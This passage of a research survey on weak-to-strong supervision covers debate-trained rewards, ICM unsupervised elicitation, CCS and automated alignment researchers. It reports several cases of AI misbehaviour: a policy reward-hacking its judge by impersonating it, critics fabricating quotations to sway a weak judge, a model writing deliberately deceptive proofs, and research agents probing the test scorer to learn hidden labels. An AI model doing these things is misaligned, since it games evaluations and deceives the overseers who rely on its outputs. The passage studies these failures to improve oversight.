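Debate can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, using verdicts from a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. Training did not use the problems' correct answers. This is closer to weak-to-strong training than the judge-only studies are, because the strong model learns from weak supervision. However, it learns from rewards for its own solutions rather than from a fixed set of labels.

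Without debate, the model learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or an opponent. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which got more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

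Peak accuracy on new problems was only slightly higher with debate (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). Training on correct answers reached 77.3%. The paper reports that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, measured from the 72.6% reached without debate. PGR is normally measured from the judge's own accuracy, which was 66.7%. On that basis, debate recovered about 76% of the gap and training without debate about 56%. The capability gap was modest, since the strong model started slightly below the judge's accuracy and finished about 8 points above it.

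The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Without debate, the strong model learned to exploit this judge sooner. A critique helped, and letting the solver reply to it helped more, bringing accuracy almost to the level with the normal judge and a single critique.

This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debate. One likely explanation is that the weakened judge was still fairly capable. It had little room to solve the problems itself, but it could probably follow objections that Gemma 7B could not. Training may also have made a difference, because the 2024 debaters were only prompted.

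However, the critics did not learn to be honest. They often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. In early runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. Their limits of up to 150 words kept the critic from dominating but left it less room to explain a subtle error.

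It is not yet clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the effect of training by generating many solutions and selecting those that a weak judge rated highly. On programming problems, selecting on the judge's rating alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most effective critiques did not clearly improve results further. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a fixed critic worked no better than no critic. The amount of optimization may explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment chose from at most 20 solutions at a time, whereas a model in reinforcement learning has many training steps to find arguments that a fixed critic cannot answer.

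## Can the strong model's own knowledge replace or correct the weak labels?

In debate, the strong model's knowledge reaches the student only through a weaker judge, which may misread the arguments. Training the strong model on its own judgments is more direct. The confidence loss partly does this by mixing the student's predictions with the weak labels. Some later methods discard the weak labels, and others use the student's judgments to estimate which weak labels are wrong.

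### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). A pretrained model labels a set of examples with no labels from outside, then trains on the result. This is a form of unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out what a model already knows about a task. ICM gives every possible labeling $D$ a score:

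$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labeled examples}\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example $x_i$, the algorithm gives the pretrained model all the other examples with their labels and records the probability the model assigns to the label $y_i$. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognizes, such as whether the arithmetic is right. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both marked true. The weight $\alpha$ is between 20 and 50.

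Mutual predictability alone would give a high score to marking every example "true", since each label would be easy to guess from the rest. This happened almost every time when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule on a task comparing chatbot replies. If the consistency rule were used by itself, it would allow any labeling without contradictions, including a random one.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

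| Statement | Intended | Reversed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | True | False |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | False | True |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True | True |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | True | False | False |

The first two statements must have opposite labels, and so must the last two, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labelings. Mutual predictability is lower for the mixed labeling and its reverse, because the model associates both honesty and correct code with harmlessness. But the fully reversed labeling is as consistent as the intended one and follows an equally clear pattern.

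Only the word "harmless" makes the reversed labels score lower than the intended ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives each intended label a probability of 95% after seeing the other three. In the reversed set, each label gets only 70%, because the other labels support the reversed pattern but the ordinary meaning of "harmless" doesn't. The log probabilities then sum to about −0.2 for the intended labels and −1.4 for the reversed ones, so the intended labels score higher. The choice of direction therefore depends entirely on what the model learned in pretraining about how people use the word.

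Scoring every possible labeling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks an example, which may already have a label, and assigns the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labeled examples. If the new label contradicts another example's label, ICM tries the consistent label combinations for those two examples and picks the highest-scoring one. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still accept the change, but this is less likely for larger falls and later in the search.

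The repair step matters because the penalty for contradictions is small. With $\alpha$ at 50, a contradictory pair is penalized no more than a drop of 0.04 in the summed log-probabilities. The search can also recover from a bad start. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong on a truthfulness test, final accuracy fell only moderately.

### How good are the labels?

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent after the model learned from each kind of label.

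| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this solution to a math problem correct?) | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA (is this answer true or a misconception?) | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 |
| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless?) | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Author gender (which blog post did a man write?) | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 |

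ICM scored within about a point of correct labels wherever correct labels were available, and on Alpaca it scored higher than crowdworkers' labels. Those crowdworker labels were noisy, since each training label came from one person while each test label combined four people's opinions.

The author-gender task is the closest to the real oversight problem, because people are worse at it than the model. Five human annotators averaged about 60%. But Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the model scored about 75% with no examples, compared with about 65% in the original experiment. A prompt without examples was therefore enough to elicit most of its superhuman ability.

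ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting the opinions of different groups of people. On a survey of global opinion, ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy and correct labels gave 71.2%, while labels as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did worse. By contrast, in OpenAI's 2023 experiment with linear classifiers, random errors did less harm than a weak supervisor's errors. The results may differ because the strong model would make ICM's errors anyway, whereas a weak supervisor's errors are new to it.

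Stronger models do better with ICM, which is promising for large capability gaps. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but roughly matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one. The comparison with good human labels is less encouraging. When Wen and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 preference pairs, ICM slightly outperformed production-quality human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On two hard test sets, most of the reward models scored near chance, but Claude 4 Sonnet reached 66% after training on the human labels, so it could evidently learn things from people that it did not get from its own judgments.

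The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with ICM's reward model and one with the human-supervised reward model. The two scored about the same on average. The ICM assistant was better on chat and safety but worse on math and code, where the human labels were probably more accurate. A separate reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so the comparison does not directly measure human preferences.

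### Simpler methods and larger datasets

Matching the performance of correct labels on these benchmarks is fairly easy. Shrivastava and colleagues had a model label some examples, put those labels in its prompt while it labeled more, and repeated the process. They call this bootstrapping, but it uses one model rather than a chain of models. Combined with a consistency rule, it recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between the untrained model and the same model prompted with correct labels. Even random labels in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the gap, probably because the examples make the task clearer.

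They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labeled all 256 examples. An overseer without correct labels would not know when to stop it. On TruthfulQA, they found that the consistency rule leaks information about the correct labels, because it makes two answers to a question share a label exactly when their correct labels match. If the model is sure about one answer, the rule determines the labels of the others. This probably inflated the 90.9% result, though Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule made results only moderately worse.

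Finetuning on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points when the training set had about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that the model learns something new from a large finetuning run, which it cannot do through elicitation alone.

### When the model picks the wrong concept

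ICM can find a concept only if the model already connects it with the task. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and asked Llama 70B to judge which was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the unlabeled poems reveals the preference. A weak supervisor's labels would reveal it, even if many were wrong.

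A harder failure to notice is a coherent labeling based on some other concept. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, raised this objection to contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. For each question, the classifier gives a probability $p^+$ that "yes" is correct and $p^-$ that "no" is correct, and training minimizes

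$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second pushes one of them toward zero. Knowledge should satisfy both conditions, but so would any other yes-or-no property. For example, if $p^+$ is 1 when the question has an even number of words and 0 when it doesn't, and $p^-$ is the opposite, both terms are zero and the classifier has a perfect score.

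Farquhar and colleagues showed that this happens in practice by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Many of the CCS classifiers learned to detect the added word perfectly, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the classifiers learned to predict Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem, because language models can represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

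Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability addresses this. ICM is more accurate than CCS on their benchmarks (90.9% against 63.0% on TruthfulQA), but those benchmarks contain no deliberate distraction such as Alice's opinion. Labels that follow Alice's opinion would also be easy to predict from one another. Mutual predictability explains why ICM favors concepts that seem natural to the model, but such a concept may still be the wrong one.

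*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* still leaves a role for people, who would write the principles the model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended, perhaps with methods such as debate. When the researchers announced the paper, they acknowledged that the algorithm gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

### Stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised methods on data with deliberate distractions. To save compute, they used repeated self-labeling as a substitute for ICM, so their results apply to ICM only indirectly. They also tested CCS and several other methods.

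On GSM8K, adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions at random lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changes of tense by less than 2. On a set of political statements, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy, even though the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct.

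The unsupervised methods also had trouble detecting rare threats. When the researchers trained them to spot malicious computer commands from examples that were at least 99% safe, none scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing numbers, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

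The methods were also overconfident about questions with no objective answer. When the data mixed math solutions with political value judgments, the methods were about as confident about the politics as about the math. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work, adds that repeated self-labeling ended up marking every politically liberal answer correct. Combining several unsupervised classifiers, or adding correct labels from easier tasks, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

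### Why coherence might favor the truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain when these methods should work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P\big(\text{answer}_n \mid \text{answers } 1, \dots, n-1\big),$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set. ICM uses a close variant that conditions each answer on all the others, not only the earlier ones. Repeated self-labeling approximates the same objective.

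Debate is an exact instance under their definition, in which each debater repeatedly revises its argument in response to the other's. Over many rounds, this process favors pairs of arguments to which the model assigns a high joint probability. The definition leaves out the judge, so it does not show that a weak judge would reach the right verdict.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem applies to a learner that has some correct labels and uses coherence to avoid overfitting them. They offer only a conjecture about when optimizing coherence alone would work as well. The theorem gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and the bound is highest when the pretrained model is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. The theory assumes that the order of the answers doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of language models.

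The closeness condition may fail on tasks beyond human ability. Pretraining teaches a model to predict mostly human text, so where people share a mistaken belief, the mistaken answers may be more coherent than the correct ones. Qiu and colleagues respond that most false belief systems conflict with something in the pretraining data, and that stronger reasoning will expose more of these conflicts. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the right answers.

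Pursuing coherence too far can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly revised its answers to math problems. Its accuracy started at 24.9%, peaked at an average of 45.9% and ended at 35.6% after 40 rounds.

In another preliminary experiment, with a very large capability gap, a 0.6-billion-parameter model judged GPT-5's solutions to advanced math problems. GPT-5 had deliberately made some of the solutions wrong but convincing. The small model gave these deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each solution individually, but the honest ones scored higher when it scored solutions to about five related problems together, by how much they made one another more likely. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, so the method might not catch a model that had learned to deceive in training.

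### Correcting the weak labels

Keeping the weak labels preserves their evidence about what the overseer wants. Wen and colleagues' automated search for weak-to-strong methods produced several ways to combine these labels with the strong model's own knowledge.

People tuned four earlier methods for comparison, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The methods were training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, a simple form of unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques for the supervisor. The elicitation method relied on answers the student gave without examples, so its result is weak evidence about the full ICM algorithm. The nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that reached 0.97 worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

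One method the agents found, called EM Posterior, reached 0.78. It treats each weak label as evidence from an unreliable witness and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid \text{weak label}) \;\propto\; P(\text{weak label} \mid y)\; P_{\text{student}}(y)$$

Here $P_{\text{student}}(y)$ is the probability the untrained student assigns to label $y$, averaged over several prompts and both orders of the two replies. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on similar examples, the corrected label gives A about a 63% chance of being better. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the corrected label gives B about a 69% chance. The confidence loss, by contrast, gives the student's prediction the same weight on every example.

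The method estimates the supervisor's reliability without correct labels, by finding the error rates that best explain the weak labels given the student's predictions. These rates vary with the supervisor's confidence and with how stable the student's predictions are across prompts. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its new predictions help correct them again. Mistakes that both models make are likely to survive, because the method treats agreement between them as evidence of reliability.

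Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, trains a CCS classifier on the student's activations and gives more weight to examples where the classifier and the supervisor agree. CCS can separate answers into two groups but does not identify which group is correct, so the method chooses the assignment that matches most of the weak labels. Even a poor supervisor can therefore help rule out a fully reversed labeling if it is right more often than not.

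The agents' scores are probably higher than a real overseer could achieve with the same methods. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the correct labels. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. They also worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Only a limit of about ten submissions across hundreds of hours suppressed this behavior.

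The agents also found shortcuts in the data. On math, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On code, they ran the programs or grouped solutions by the model that wrote them. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used these shortcuts. But even without cheating, picking the method with the best test score out of many tends to overstate how good that method is.

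Results on new tasks were uneven. After some retuning, the best chat method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the best human-tuned result. A second method reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgments from before training, which were much weaker on code.

The same dependence may explain why EM Posterior gained only 0.5 points on Claude Sonnet 4, which was within the noise. The model's untrained preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited these preferences poorly, because they had the model choose between A and B without reasoning first.

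In a later project, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on problems that already had benchmarks, such as deception and jailbreaks, instead of tasks that are hard to supervise. One reason was safety, because on such tasks people could misjudge the work and miss an automated researcher's errors.
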